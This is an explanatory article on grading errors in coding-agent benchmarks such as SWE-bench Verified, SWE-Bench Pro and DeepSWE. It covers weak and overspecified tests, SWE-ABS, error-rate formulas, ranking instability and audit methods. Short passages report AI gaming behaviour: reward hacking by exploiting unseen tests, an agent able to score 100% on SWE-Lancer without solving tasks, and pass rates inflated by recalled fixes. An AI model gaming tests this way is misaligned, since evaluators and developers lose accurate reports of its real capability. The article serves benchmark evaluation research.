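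Some mutants can't be killed because they behave exactly like the original. For example, if a loop counts up from 0 in steps of one and stops when the counter equals 10, a mutant that stops at 10 or more does the same thing. These equivalent mutants should be left out of the score, but no program can recognise all of them, and checking them by hand is slow. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that any mutant the developers' full suite missed was equivalent, which excluded between 0.4% and 35% of the mutants, depending on the program. That was workable for comparing parts of a suite, but it would be useless for judging a benchmark, because every full suite would score 100% by definition. Du and colleagues avoided the problem for GPU kernels by counting only faults that some known input exposes.

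Running the tests on thousands of mutants also takes a lot of computing time. In experiments that Jia and Harman describe, a random 10% of the mutants was only 16% less effective than the full set, so a sample may be enough for a rough score.

### Do injected faults resemble an agent's mistakes?

Mutation analysis rests on two assumptions from the 1970s. The first is that programmers are competent, so a wrong program is close to a correct one. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues describe such a programmer in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* as having a good understanding of the task. The second assumption, the coupling effect, is that tests that catch small faults will also catch most complicated ones. In experiments by Offutt, tests that killed all mutants with one change also killed over 99% of those with two or three. But even a mutant with three small changes differs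 from a program based on a misunderstood specification.

Studies of real bugs differ on how well mutation scores predict whether a test suite will detect them. According to Chen and colleagues, Just and colleagues found a moderate to strong correlation, even after accounting for coverage. Papadakis and colleagues found almost no correlation once they fixed the size of the suite. Chen and colleagues attribute that result largely to the limit on the correlation.

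Coding agents often violate the first assumption. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu and colleagues examined 100 agent patches that the original SWE-bench tests had accepted and their stronger tests rejected. They classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. Only one was an off-by-one error, the kind of slip that traditional mutants imitate well. The sample contains only mistakes that the new tests could catch, so the true mix may differ.

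One of the logic errors concerns the "Save as new" button in Django's administration pages, which copies a record. According to the issue, the button should appear for users who may add records, instead of for those who may change them. An agent wrote code that required both permissions. None of the original tests covered a user who could add records but not change them. Mutation rules such as swapping a plus and a minus can't reproduce this mistake, because it comes from misreading the issue.

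### How SWE-ABS writes new tests

SWE-ABS uses GPT-5 to write additional tests in two stages, the first guided by coverage and the second by mutants. UTBoost and EvalPlus also add tests, but neither targets the specific lines or mistakes that the existing tests miss.

The first stage has four steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference solution and the original tests, and writes additional tests for unusual cases.
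2. It reviews these tests for details that only the reference solution would have, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them.
3. A technique called program slicing finds the lines related to the patch. Starting from each changed line, it looks backwards for lines that affect it and forwards for lines that it affects.
4. SWE-ABS measures which of those lines the tests run, and GPT-5 writes tests for the rest.

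For example, suppose a patch changes the line that multiplies a price by a tax rate. The slice includes the earlier line that looks up the rate and the later line that adds the tax to the total, but not a line that records the customer's name. Yu and colleagues restrict the slice to the function or class that the patch changes. This keeps the analysis fast, but it can miss problems in code elsewhere that calls the changed function.

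In the second stage, GPT-5 writes up to two mutants per task, each meant to be a plausible but wrong patch that passes the original tests. In one astropy task, a file reader has to accept "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. The mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No", and the original tests cover only the first two. This mutant looks much more like a real agent's mistake than a swapped operator does.

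Mutants written by a language model can still be equivalent to the reference solution. For a task in the charting library matplotlib, GPT-5 explained how its mutant would break the grid settings, then produced code that differed from the reference solution only by a missing comment. SWE-ABS therefore takes a majority vote of three model judgements on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves like the reference solution. On 100 mutants, the verdicts about behaviour agreed with human labels 98% of the time.

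SWE-ABS then runs the tests from the first stage on the remaining mutants. If a wrong mutant passes, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it. If an equivalent mutant fails, the tests are probably too strict, and GPT-5 loosens them.

### A line that runs but is never properly tested

The task django-10973 shows why the second stage is useful. Django can start `psql`, the command-line client of the PostgreSQL database, and the task is to make Django pass the password to it through the `PGPASSWORD` environment variable. Environment variables must be text, so the reference solution stores `str(passwd)`, which converts the password to text if it isn't text already.

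The original tests use only text passwords, such as "secret", which work with or without the `str()` conversion. Of the patches that passed these tests, 25 omitted it. Line coverage looks complete because the tests run the relevant line, and the conversion adds no branch that could lower branch coverage. However, a mutant with `str()` removed would survive, revealing the gap in the tests. The strengthened test uses a whole number as the password, and the 25 patches fail it.

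These patches are wrong only if a numeric password is a legitimate input. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. The reference solution handles numbers, and a user might well type 123456 into a settings file without quotation marks. But a developer could argue that passwords should be text and that the test enforces a precaution nobody asked for.

### What the new tests rejected

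Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and another agent had the highest score under the new tests, at 65.4%. The paper counts a task as strengthened if at least one previously accepted patch fails the new tests, and SWE-ABS strengthened 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%).

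The results were similar on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents score much lower. SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for 97 of 150 tasks, all chosen from those that at least one agent had passed, so even difficult tasks can have weak tests.

The contributions of the two stages were very unequal:

| Tests | Tasks strengthened | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's first additional tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
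| With tests for uncovered lines | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With tests against wrong patches | 251 | 14.6 points |

For three quarters of the strengthened tasks, asking a capable model for more tests was enough, without coverage data or mutants. Covering the remaining lines strengthened only eight more tasks, while using mutants strengthened another 53 (the paper's text gives 44, which doesn't match its table). This fits the older finding that coverage stops being useful once the tests run all the code. But Yu and colleagues didn't try the mutants without the coverage step, so these counts may partly reflect the order of the stages.

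### Stronger tests or stricter ones?

The number of strengthened tasks is a seriously flawed measure of quality, because it also rises when a new test rejects a correct patch. A suite that rejected everything except the reference solution would count as strengthening every task that an agent had solved differently.

Yu and colleagues therefore inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand. In 53 tasks, the tests checked for details of the reference solution that the issue didn't require. In one pytest task, the program crashed when it tried to display raw bytes. The reference solution displays them safely but shortens the result to 42 characters, although the function it uses allows 240 by default. A generated test allowed at most 42 characters, so it would have rejected a sound fix that kept the default. This test had passed both the review in the first stage and the check against equivalent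 mutants.

The researchers corrected the tests in those 53 tasks before calculating the main results. They call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but it is the share of tasks with a faulty test. The paper doesn't measure the share of correct patches that the tests rejected.

Even after the corrections, the 53 tasks account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections, or almost a quarter, although they are only about a tenth of the benchmark. Their original tests may have been unusually weak, or some of the corrected tests may still be too strict. Leaving these tasks out gives a more cautious result of 206 strengthened tasks and 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2% of those previously accepted. That figure still depends on the authors' judgement that the tests for the other 447 tasks are fair.

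Strengthening a test suite tends to create false negatives because each added test could reject a correct patch. SWE-ABS confirms that the reference solution passes each new test, but a correct patch that works differently could still fail.

Aiming for a high score on either measure can also tie a suite too closely to the reference solution. Covering every line of that solution means testing any code that the developer included for convenience. Killing every mutant is riskier. If a mutant changes the 42 in the pytest solution to 43, only a test that requires 42 can kill it. A suite with a mutation score of 100% could therefore reject any solution that behaves differently from the reference, even in details that the specification leaves open. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues instruct their model judges to discard any mutant that changes a value the issue doesn't specify.

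Loosening a test doesn't always remove the problem either. One generated test for astropy required an exact error message. After the review, it required only the names of two columns and the phrases "expected", "found" and "first column". A patch that reports "required column 'time' is missing; got 'flux'" would still fail, even though the message is clear.

The equivalent mutants are supposed to expose such tests, but GPT-5 writes them after seeing the reference solution, so they are likely to share its structure and wording. Each task also has at most two mutants of any kind. Correct patches by people or agents who had never seen the reference solution would be a better check, because they would differ from it in ways that GPT-5 might not think of.

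## How far do grading errors move scores and rankings?

Most benchmarks contain both weak tests, which raise scores by passing incorrect patches, and overspecified tests, which lower scores by failing correct ones. The net effect depends on how often each error occurs and how many of the agent's patches are correct.

### From the true rate to the score

Let p be the true rate, the share of tasks for which the agent's patch is correct. Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong patches that the tests accept, and b the false-negative rate, the share of correct patches that they reject. The observed pass rate q counts the correct patches that pass plus the wrong patches that pass:

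q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Solving for p gives the true rate behind an observed score:

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose an agent submits 1,000 patches, 600 of them correct, and the tests accept 8.5% of wrong patches and reject 24% of correct ones. Then 456 correct patches and 34 wrong ones pass, for a score of 49%. If the error rates are known, the true share of correct patches can be calculated from the score as (0.49 − 0.085) / (0.76 − 0.085) = 0.60, where 0.76 and 0.085 are the pass rates for correct and wrong patches.

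These error rates raise the scores of weak agents and lower those of strong ones. An agent with a true success rate of 10% scores 15%, and one with a true rate of 90% scores 69%. At a true rate of about 26%, the false positives and false negatives cancel out, so the score is right even though one verdict in eight is wrong. As models improve, false negatives matter more because there are more correct patches to reject and fewer wrong ones to accept.

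The second formula is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If the false-negative rate in the example were 15% instead of 24%, a score of 49% would imply a true rate of 53%. If it were 33%, the same score would imply a true rate of 69%.

### Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The rates in the example come from an audit that Datacurve published in May 2026 together with its own benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran 10 agent configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem.

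| Benchmark | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

It is unclear what the 8.5% and 24% are percentages of, but both are probably shares of all runs. They would then add up to 32.5%, which fits VentureBeat's report of wrong verdicts on about a third of the runs. The same article says that the SWE-Bench Pro tests accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time, which suggests shares of wrong and of correct patches, as in the formula. But in that case the overall error rate would be a weighted average of the two figures and couldn't exceed 24%. The one-third figure could also be a mistake, if somebody added two rates that have different denominators.

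On the second reading, the true rate is the score minus the wrong patches accepted plus the correct patches rejected, or 49 − 8.5 + 24 = 64.5%, compared with 60% on the first reading. The tests would also be considerably less accurate, rejecting 37% of correct patches (24 of every 64.5) and accepting 24% of wrong ones (8.5 of every 35.5). The choice of reading hardly matters for DeepSWE, where GPT-5.5's score of 70% becomes 70.7% or 70.8%.

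Datacurve has an interest in this result because it supports replacing SWE-Bench Pro with Datacurve's own product. However, it published the tasks, the agents' trajectories and the harness, so others can check the work. The effective sample is also smaller than the 900 runs per benchmark, because those runs covered only 30 tasks and one overspecified test can reject correct patches from all ten configurations. If every task were either entirely sound or entirely broken, a figure of 24% from 30 tasks would have a margin of error of about 15 points.

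### When errors change the order

If all agents have the same two error rates, their order stays the same and the gaps between them shrink:

difference in scores = (1 − a − b) × difference in true rates

On the first reading of Datacurve's figures, grading errors multiply the true gap between two agents by 0.675, so a lead of 10 points appears as 6.75. The better agent still tends to score higher, but a benchmark needs roughly twice as many tasks to show that the lead isn't due to chance.

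This compression could partly explain why models within about 30 points of each other on SWE-Bench Pro spread over 70 points on DeepSWE. It can't be the whole reason, because Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, and an agent that solved nothing would get at most 24% from false positives, even on the less favourable reading. The SWE-Bench Pro tasks must also be easier for Haiku, or more familiar.

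Grading errors can reverse the ranking of two agents if the error rates differ between them. Suppose agent A has a true success rate of 60% and agent B has one of 57%. With the error rates from the first example, A scores 49% and B scores 47%. Now suppose the tests reject only 18% of B's correct patches, because B tends to write code the way the original developers did. B's score rises to 50.4%, which puts it ahead of A.

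Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that an agent that passes an overspecified test has guessed the detail missing from the specification, inferred it from the repository or recalled it from training. A model that remembers the original fix would therefore have fewer false negatives than an equally skilled model that doesn't.

Error rates differ between agents. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) uses the SWE-ABS results to compare the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, with a range across agents from 10.8% to 23.2%. After allowing for chance, the rejection rates still vary by about 2 points, while neighbours on the leaderboard are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. The rejection rates are shares of accepted patches, so they can't replace a in the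 formula. For example, if an agent passes 75% of tasks and the new tests reject 17.7% of those passes, the rejected patches cover 13% of all tasks. If all its failing patches are also wrong, the original tests accepted 35% of its wrong patches.

### Stronger tests, looser tests

When Yu and colleagues regraded patches with the SWE-ABS tests, all 30 agents changed rank and the leader dropped to fifth. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82.

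Aggarwal and Hu corrected for the opposite error, where overspecified tests reject correct patches. They had a model loosen the tests for tasks that two other model judgements had flagged as overspecified, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. This time, 61% passed. If all the patches that passed are correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank. JoyCode would gain 33 tasks but fall ten places because other submissions would gain more.

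That gain is an upper bound, because a loosened test can also let wrong patches pass. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed, and most of the newly passing patches they inspected had missed a related case. Scores rose much less there, by 2 to 6 tasks per submission, partly because far fewer patches were eligible.

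The two studies share many submissions, including the five that led the SWE-ABS comparison. One study regraded only patches that had passed and the other only patches that had failed, so it is possible to add the two changes together:

| Agent | Original score | Stronger tests | Looser tests | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 87.8% | 71.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 86.0% | 74.0% |
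| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 84.4% | 71.4% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 83.8% | 69.2% |

The last column is a rough estimate, because some patches that pass the looser tests would probably fail the stronger ones, and some that the stronger tests reject may be correct. Still, it suggests that the errors largely offset each other, leaving the scores 3 to 8 points too high instead of 12 to 17. A single correction is also a poor guide to rank, since Rovo Dev comes last of the five with stronger tests and second with looser ones.

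This may be because some agents write more patches that fix the main problem but differ from the reference solution in the details. Such patches can pass looser tests but fail stronger ones. Whether they should fail depends on each task's specification.

### Why rankings can be both fragile and stable

Other evidence makes rankings look robust. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) used a scoring method that runs no tests to rate the failing patches of 15 systems on SWE-bench Verified. Ranking the systems by these ratings gave almost the same order as ranking them by tasks solved, with a correlation of 0.968. The correlation was still 0.914 on the 42 tasks that every system failed. Systems that solve more tasks evidently also write better failing patches, which would be surprising if test errors determined the order.

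These results are compatible because test errors rarely close a gap of 20 points, but almost any change to the grading will reorder neighbouring agents, which are often one or two tasks apart. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, the weaker set of additional tests from UTBoost lowered scores by 0.7 points on average, and the rank correlation was 0.98, yet 24 of the 30 agents changed rank. The number of agents that change rank is therefore a poor measure of how badly the tests had distorted a leaderboard.

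When Dong and colleagues corrected the verdicts with the SWE-ABS tests, 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs of agents that weren't tied switched order. Deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random also reversed about 8. The order of neighbours was mostly noise before the correction and is no more reliable after it. None of the 45 possible pairs among the top ten differed significantly under the original tests. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), an analysis of 254 public submissions, likewise found too little evidence to separate adjacent ranks.

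The stronger SWE-ABS tests still narrowed the group of leading agents, though they didn't establish an order within it. With the original tests, 23 of the top 30 agents were statistically indistinguishable from the leader, compared with only five with the stronger tests. This result depends on the SWE-ABS tests being fair, and a similar analysis with looser tests might identify a different group.

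### The noise ceiling

A benchmark with many overspecified tests has a noise ceiling, a score above which gains no longer reflect the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. If the tests for 30% of tasks rejected every solution written from the specification alone, a perfect programmer would score 70%.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automated pipeline with human supervision identified 27.4% as broken, and a separate review by software engineers identified 34.1%. Yet the best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

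A score of 80.3% is possible because some broken tasks can still be passed. Some have weak tests that accept incomplete fixes, which raises scores. The pipeline put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, and the engineers put 9.4%. Another 23% to 25% of tasks are broken in other ways. If none of these could be passed, the highest possible score would be 75% to 77%. The model scored higher than that, so it must have passed some tasks with unfair tests or misleading instructions.

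If exactly 30% of tasks are broken, a model could score 80.3% by passing all the broken tasks and 72% of the sound ones, or by passing about a third of the broken tasks and all the sound ones. The score is therefore compatible with any pass rate from 72% to 100% on the sound tasks.

Agents pass a substantial share of the unfair tasks on SWE-bench Verified. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 23% of its tasks as overspecified, and the top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of these and 88% of the rest. An agent that solved every unflagged task and 31% of the flagged ones would score about 84%.

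An audit by OpenAI suggests a similar ceiling of about 84%. It found tests that reject correct code in at least 59.4% of the 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10%. The top ten agents score between 76% and 80%, so better coding skill may raise their scores by only 4 to 8 points.

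*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) instead uses the highest score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. This method needs no audit, but a high score may include passes that the agent didn't earn. On SWE-Bench Pro, the method would give a ceiling of at least 80.3%, well above the share of sound tasks.

Repairing the tasks is a better way to check whether they were holding scores down. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, many of them because of faults in the grading setup. Claude Opus 5 then solved 99.4% of the remaining 642. The paper also examined 27 repaired instructions, 18 of which belonged to tasks that every agent configuration had failed before the repair. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18 tasks.

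The new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones, because the repaired instructions state details that agents previously had to guess, and 89 tasks have been removed. On the repaired benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 99.1%, two tasks behind Opus 5, but the team warns that such small differences don't reflect differences in capability.

### Verdicts as training rewards

The factor 1 − a − b also matters when developers use test results to train a model. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that earn more than the group's average reward. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, correct attempts earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that if errors depend only on whether an attempt is correct, they scale the training signal by the difference between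 these averages, 1 − a − b. With the first set of error rates, the signal is about two thirds as strong as it should be but still points in the right direction.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that experiments that add random errors to the rewards tend to find training fairly robust. But real test suites make the same mistakes every time, which random errors don't imitate well. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which flips unit-test results at random during training, acknowledges that its controlled experiments don't model such persistent errors.

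The median function from the first worked example shows the difference. Suppose all the tests use lists of odd length. A model makes eight attempts, of which two are correct, four have the even-length bug and two crash. Six attempts pass, so the average reward is 0.75. Each passing attempt gets 0.25 more than the average, so training reinforces both the correct and the buggy versions. The buggy version was already more common, so it may well become the model's usual answer. Once every attempt passes, all the rewards are equal, so training doesn't move the model towards the correct version.

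A suite that errs only by rejecting correct code harms training differently. If an overspecified test fails all eight attempts, the rewards are again equal and the model learns nothing from the task. If one correct attempt happens to match the detail the test requires, training makes that solution more likely and the other correct ones less likely. The model learns an arbitrary convention, which wastes effort but may be harmless.

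False positives are therefore usually the more serious error in training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) similarly argues that they lead more directly to reward hacking. A model can exploit tests it never sees by trying many solutions and receiving a reward for the ones that pass.

Both errors can occur on the same task. In the median example, an overspecified test rejected the correct program's "2.0" and accepted the buggy program's "2". If seven attempts are correct but print "2.0", and the eighth has the bug, only the buggy attempt earns a reward. Both error rates for that task are 100% and 1 − a − b is −1, so training pushes the model away from the correct answer, even if the average of 1 − a − b over the whole suite is well above zero.

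## Which safeguards are recommended, and what do they achieve?

Some precautions against grading errors, such as rerunning the reference solution, take almost no effort, while others take hundreds of hours of expert work. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist lists the main ones.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues surveyed the benchmarks that major AI developers used between January 2024 and March 2025 and selected 17 that test agents. They turned the flaws and good practices they found into a checklist, adding advice from research on software testing and their own experience of building benchmarks. The items on code tests (O.d to O.f) and on the task environment (T.4 to T.10) rest on very different kinds of evidence:

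| Item | What it asks for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| O.d.1 | Somebody checks the tests for correctness and quality | Wrong patches that passed SWE-bench |
| O.d.2 | Objective measures of test quality, such as coverage | General testing advice |
| O.e.1, O.e.2 | Fuzz inputs that include edge cases and vary in type, memory layout and range | KernelBench overstated correctness by about 31 points |
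| O.e.3 | Fuzz inputs that affect the output | METR's work on KernelBench |
| O.f.1 | End-to-end tests that exercise all relevant code | General testing advice |
| O.f.2 | No flaky results | General testing advice |
| T.4 | No data left over from earlier runs | KernelBench left answers in GPU memory |
| T.5 | No access to the answers | An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without solving anything |
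| T.6 | A setup that doesn't change | OSWorld understated one agent's score by up to 28 points |
| T.7, T.8 | Verified reference answers and solvable tasks | Mostly practice in other benchmarks |
| T.9 | An automatic solver that completes every task | Judgement |
| T.10 | No loopholes in the implementation | Success rates on CVE-Bench fell by 10% after a repair |

(The paper lists sources for only nine of the ten T items, so the last two rows follow the items' wording.)

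The measured effects show how much damage a flaw did in one benchmark, not how much a typical benchmark would improve if its designers followed the checklist. Only CVE-Bench has a before-and-after comparison, and the checklist's lead author also led the work on that benchmark. Later research supports some of the items drawn from general advice more than others. For example, coverage exposed few weak tests in SWE-bench Verified that a model hadn't already found without it.

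Thirteen further items concern reporting. Under them, designers should publish the data and harness, guard against contamination, plan updates, and state which ability they are measuring and whether the score is for a model or a whole agent. Designers should also describe known flaws and estimate their effect, give confidence intervals, and report scores for human experts and for a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

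When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity, and none met every reporting item. Eight didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their design. Only MLE-bench reported statistical significance, and only GAIA reported a trivial baseline. A trivial baseline such as a do-nothing agent would have immediately exposed the impossible tasks in τ-bench.

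A benchmark can also earn a point without deserving it. SWE-bench Verified gets full marks for having checked its tests (O.d.1), but the stated reason is that the tests come from GitHub and the paper mentions no verification process, which would justify a zero. The paper that assigns the score also uses Verified elsewhere as its example of insufficient tests.

Estimating the effect of a known flaw is harder than the checklist suggests. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this item with BIRD, a benchmark of database queries. A check of 500 tasks found errors in 11.65% of the reference queries. Their formula assumes that 11.65% of passes and 11.65% of failures are mistaken, which lowers a score of 60% to 57.7%. But when a reference query is wrong, nearly every correct answer fails and few wrong answers pass, so the true rate is probably above 60%.

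### Human screening

To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that received a 2 or 3 from even one developer, which eliminated 68.3% of them. It chose the final 500 from the rest, keeping as many of the hardest as possible.

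Discarding a task if even one reviewer objects catches more flaws but removes more sound tasks. Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each notices a given flaw half the time and wrongly objects to a fifth of the sound tasks. Together they would miss 12.5% of the flaws and discard 49% of the sound tasks. OpenAI accepted this trade-off and described its filter as probably overzealous.

The screening helped. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Agents' scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the gain wasn't only due to easier tasks.

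Later audits found that the review still left many overspecified tests. It also did little about weak tests, because neither question asked whether wrong code could pass, and reviewers could mention this only in a free-text field. The many wrong patches that later studies found are therefore mostly evidence of a gap in the instructions rather than of careless reviewers.

Human review costs about $100 and takes just over an hour per task, according to *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026). Longer review doesn't guarantee sound tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks received an average of three hours of human review each, according to *Every Benchmark is Broken*, yet Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks.

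### Tasks written for the benchmark

A benchmark's designers can write new tasks and tests together instead of screening tests that developers wrote for another purpose. Datacurve did this for DeepSWE, whose 113 tasks cover 91 open-source projects in five languages. Epoch AI explains that the solutions were never submitted to those projects, so agents can't find them there, and that the hand-written tests check observable behaviour instead of a particular implementation. Agents can therefore organise their code however they like. The tasks are also larger than most, with reference solutions that average 668 lines according to Datacurve, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro.

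VentureBeat reported that Datacurve's own audit found both of DeepSWE's error rates to be close to zero. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result from an independent check in *Veritas*, a paper on generating graders automatically. They excluded seven tasks whose reference solutions failed or gave unstable results in their setup. For each of the other 106, they removed one block of changed lines at a time from the reference solution and reran the tests. On 36 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still got full marks.

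The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Datacurve examined code that agents had written for 30 tasks, and agents may rarely leave out the part that the tests miss. The missing block may also have made no difference to users in some of the 36 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues removed single lines instead of blocks, the tests for 50 tasks passed a shortened patch, but in at least 18 of those tasks the missing line was only a comment or documentation. They still consider DeepSWE's tests the strongest they examined.

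### Repairing existing benchmarks

Repairing a flawed benchmark takes less work than writing a new one. According to Aggarwal and Hu, SWE-Bench Pro Verified started from 119 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that people had publicly reported as faulty, and revised 102 of them. It revised 75 of those because the tests required strings, types, orderings or edge-case behaviour that the task didn't specify.

A repair that starts from reported flaws misses those nobody has reported. OpenAI estimates that roughly 220 tasks are broken, twice as many as the repair covered. Aggarwal and Hu's model judges flagged 201 tasks beyond those 75 as overspecified. If the judges wrongly flag 4% of sound tasks, as they did on SWE-bench Verified, at most 26 of the 201 flags are false alarms, but nobody has measured that rate on SWE-Bench Pro.

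After Buchanan and colleagues fixed the 28 defective tasks in Terminal-Bench, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the agents' ranking hardly changed (rank correlation of 0.958).

A repair can also make a test too weak. Aggarwal and Hu accepted a loosened test only if the unfixed code still failed, the reference solution passed, and patches that had passed before still passed. These checks keep the repaired test from rejecting more code than before, but it can still accept wrong patches. In one task from the code checker pylint, the loosened test accepts any absolute path that contains the word "pylint", including wrong ones such as `/tmp/pylint`. A proper check also needs wrong patches that the new test must reject.

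### Models as auditors

Models can inspect tasks for flaws much more cheaply than people can. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used models to audit 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for less than $15, or about 30 cents each. The models' accuracy depends heavily on the kind of flaw.

SPICE has a model rate tasks on the scales that OpenAI's reviewers used, and combines several passes into a consensus. According to Aggarwal and Hu, it matched the reviewers' majority verdict on 87.3% of 110 tasks when judging the issue, but on only 68.5% when judging the tests. Its scale for tests covers both weak and overspecified tests, so maintainers can't tell from a bad rating whether to make the tests stricter or looser.

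*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* attributes such mistakes to fixed instructions and proposes ExLabel, which looks up lessons from similar tasks that people have already labelled. In one Django task, the issue asks for a warning about use of an outdated feature, but the test requires exact wording. A model without these lessons called the test adequate. ExLabel wrongly flagged 15.1% of adequate test suites on tasks where all the human reviewers agreed, and it would probably do worse on borderline cases.

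For *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) read all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by hand and found 68 (13.6%) whose pull request doesn't match the issue. In one, the pull request resolves three issues but the agent sees only one of them. Their automated checker was right on up to 92% of tasks in other datasets, but if mismatches were as rare there as in Verified, a checker that approved every task would be right on 86.4%.

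*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents Auto Benchmark Audit, an automated auditor that reported major problems in 25.7% of tasks across 168 benchmarks, and in 14.1% of coding tasks. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed 21 problems, which provided an unusually good test of the auditor. It found 14 of them, or 17 including partial matches. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of the 56 major findings they checked across 12 benchmarks.

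Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%. This doesn't prove the tasks were faulty, since removing any unusually hard tasks would also raise scores.

An auditor can also flag a faulty task for the wrong reason. For example, a test might require an exact error message, but the auditor objects to an unrelated library version. A maintainer who followed its advice would leave the fault in place. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* (2026) introduced Task Verification Bench, which uses defects that maintainers have acknowledged. Counting any flag as a detection overstated recall, the share of defects found, by up to 54 percentage points. When the auditor had to name the right cause, it found 35–60% of the defects.

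When judges screen a benchmark for overspecified tasks, false alarms matter as much as recall. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are overspecified. At the error rates Aggarwal and Hu measured, their panel of two judges would find 89 of them and wrongly flag 16 sound tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol alone would find 94 but wrongly flag 72. The panel did no better than Claude Opus 5.5 alone, so adding a second judge mainly protects against relying on the less accurate model.

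### Can models check the tests that grade models?

A model auditor may overlook the same things as the agents being graded. For example, an issue may have two reasonable readings, while its test accepts only the first. If one family of models always chooses that reading, an auditor from the same family may miss the second and classify the test as fair. The benchmark will then keep favouring that family. Using auditors from different companies helps, but less than it seems to, because the models learn from much of the same text.

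Models can also wrongly treat a benchmark as correct. In *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, access to the harness led GPT-5.4 to attribute benchmark-caused failures to its own code. Gemini tended not to make this mistake.

Running code provides evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. For *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues had a model inspect the graders of Agents' Last Exam, another agent benchmark. The first model reported 723 suspected defects, and a second model tried to refute them but failed for 158. The team then ran counterexamples for 70, which confirmed 36 and refuted two. Most of the remaining tests were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the team's environment.

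Running a test on a program can prove that the test accepts it, but someone still has to judge whether the specification allows that program.

Statistics can also help find flawed questions. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* flags questions that produce unusual patterns in models' answers, then sends them to experts. For example, if strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. Up to 84% of the questions ranked most suspicious were flawed, but this result doesn't come from coding tests, and the method can miss a flaw that affects all models equally.

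### Expert reviewers and model judges

Experts can grade the work in place of tests. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experienced professionals compare a model's output with a human expert's without knowing which is which. An expert reviewing code can notice that a library is unused or that a patch would be hard to maintain.

Unlike a test suite, expert review has to be repeated for every new agent. At an hour per patch, 500 patches would take 500 hours. Experts also disagree. METR found that maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches their projects had already merged. Reviewing a random sample is therefore a better use of experts' time than grading every patch.

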